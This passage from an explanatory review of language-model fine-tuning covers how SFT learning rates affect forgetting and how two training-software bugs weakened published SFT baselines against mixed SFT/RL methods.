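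Multiple-choice scores have less room to fall than written-test scores because guessing sets a floor under them, but this explains only a small part of the difference in losses. The starting model scored about 30 points above guessing on the multiple-choice tests and lost at most about a quarter of that margin. On the written tests, it lost between a third and four fifths of its starting score.

A more likely explanation is that a multiple-choice test only requires the model to prefer the right option from a fixed list, while a written answer must also have the right form, follow the instructions and continue correctly for hundreds of tokens. Fine-tuning on short tool calls or legal explanations could disrupt the model's ability to write such answers while leaving its knowledge intact, much as in the quickly reversible forgetting that Zheng and colleagues studied.

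Another experiment by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues shows how this can happen. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, on medical answers without written-out reasoning. After SFT, its answers shrank from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. After SDFT on the same data, its answers were still about 4,200 tokens long, and its accuracy rose to 43.7%. SFT seems to have made the model reason less, which lowered its accuracy even on the subject it was trained on.

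The evidence for lost expression is still indirect, because the two groups of tests cover different abilities. A model could keep its knowledge of history and lose some of its skill at algebra. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms, for example with a multiple-choice version of the mathematics problems.

These experiments also don't show whether the losses would last. The main runs had two epochs, and a few had three. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, instruction following fell sharply at first and recovered over eight epochs. Longer training might reverse some of the losses here too, although the training answers in the two studies were very different.

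### How general is the advice to train gently?

Lin, Wang and colleagues had already found that smaller learning rates reduce forgetting in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025). They trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, where the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. They measured retention as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

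| Model | Rate of $10^{-6}$: MedCalc | Retention | Rate of $5\times10^{-6}$: MedCalc | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |

On average, the higher learning rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Gemma did worse on both measures at the higher rate, while Qwen2.5-3B gained five points.

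No single learning rate is safe for every experiment. The rate that did so much damage here, $5\times10^{-6}$, is half the lower rate in Joshi and colleagues' tool-use comparison. The studies use different models, data and batches, so a developer can't copy a learning rate from one to another.

Lin, Wang and colleagues also trained models to label how well a product matched a search query. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ gave a better trade-off than $5\times10^{-6}$ when the training answers included reasoning, but the two rates worked about equally well when the answers contained only the label.

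They explain this with a simplified theory in which each update shifts the model's probabilities part of the way towards the new data. If training has to improve the loss on the new data by $\Delta$, the increase in loss on general text is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. The first remains however gently the model trains, so the theory allows some loss for any real gain.

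For a fixed limit on general loss, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of tokens per answer to which the model assigns very low probability. Quadrupling $s$ halves the largest safe step. A bare label has few such tokens, which fits the result. But these are upper limits, so they don't prove that larger steps cause more forgetting.

The same reasoning led to a method that gives unlikely tokens less weight in the loss. At the higher learning rate, it raised average retention on the three models from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8% to 54.2%. Retention was still far below the 69.2% for ordinary SFT at the lower rate.

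A small learning rate can also limit how much a model learns. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports results from training Qwen3-4B on Galician, a language spoken in northwestern Spain. The score was how often the trained model's replies beat the starting model's, with ties counting as half. Ordinary SFT scored 89.0% but lost an average of 14.3 points on four general tests. SFT with a small learning rate lost only 0.7 points but scored 77.5%.

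### Software errors that weakened SFT

SFT appears to forget more than it has to when the learning rate is too high or the selection rule ignores older abilities. Other errors make it appear to learn less than it can, as in a case that Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced to two bugs in widely used training software in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*.

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that reduces the memory needed for training. When a batch is too big for the graphics processors, the software splits it into pieces, computes an update from each, and adds the updates together. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the update from the first piece and silently discarded the rest. The bug entered the code in September 2024 and also affected other training tools that used this mode.

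The other bug gave every piece of a batch the same weight, whatever its length. If one piece has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 with an average loss of 2, the correct average is 1.9. The buggy software would use 1.5 because it gives tokens in the shorter piece too much weight.

To measure the bugs' effect, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With both bugs, the model's average score on six tests was 48.3%. Fixing the weighting alone raised it to 49.1%, fixing DeepSpeed alone to 53.4%, and fixing both to 54.0%. Training with separate software that didn't have the bugs gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

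The 5.7 points mattered because several papers had used the weakened SFT runs as a baseline for "mixed-policy" methods, which combine SFT and RL in a single stage. The DeepSpeed bug didn't affect the new methods, which ran on other software, so it lowered only the baseline scores. The table compares the corrected runs with the published scores of four such methods. The last column averages three tests of science and general knowledge.

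| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics tests | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |

After the correction, SFT alone beat two of the four mixed methods at mathematics, and SFT followed by RL beat all four by at least 3.8 points. SRFT kept its lead in other subjects. With Llama 3.1 8B, which was pretrained on less mathematics, corrected SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7% on five mathematics tests, while the best mixed method averaged 21.5%. That gap is less certain because the published Llama results used a different prompt format.

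Contamination doesn't explain the new ranking. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized many older test questions, but they found no sign of memorization on AIME 2025. On that test, SFT followed by RL scored 29.8%, and the best mixed method scored 26.4%.

The winning sequence uses both SFT and RL, so these results don't favor SFT over RL. RL added 4.8 points in mathematics and 7.5 in other subjects. Much of the gain in other subjects came from GPQA-Diamond, where RL raised the SFT model's score from 24.6%, about what guessing would give, to 40.6%. Some of that rise may come from better presentation of answers the model could already produce.

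SRFT's SFT baseline was weak instead because its developers had used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in the other studies. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it averaged 48.3%, compared with 53.8% for their own settings. Using their settings reduced SRFT's lead over SFT on the same tests from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The better rate, $5\times10^{-5}$, caused severe forgetting in the tool-use comparison. That experiment adapted an instruction-tuned model to a narrow task, whereas Limozin and colleagues taught a base model to reason at length, which probably requires a larger change. In their experiment, the higher rate also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, the only test outside mathematics, from 46.5% to 50.2%. They didn't test instruction following or refusals, so it is unknown whether the higher rate harmed those abilities.
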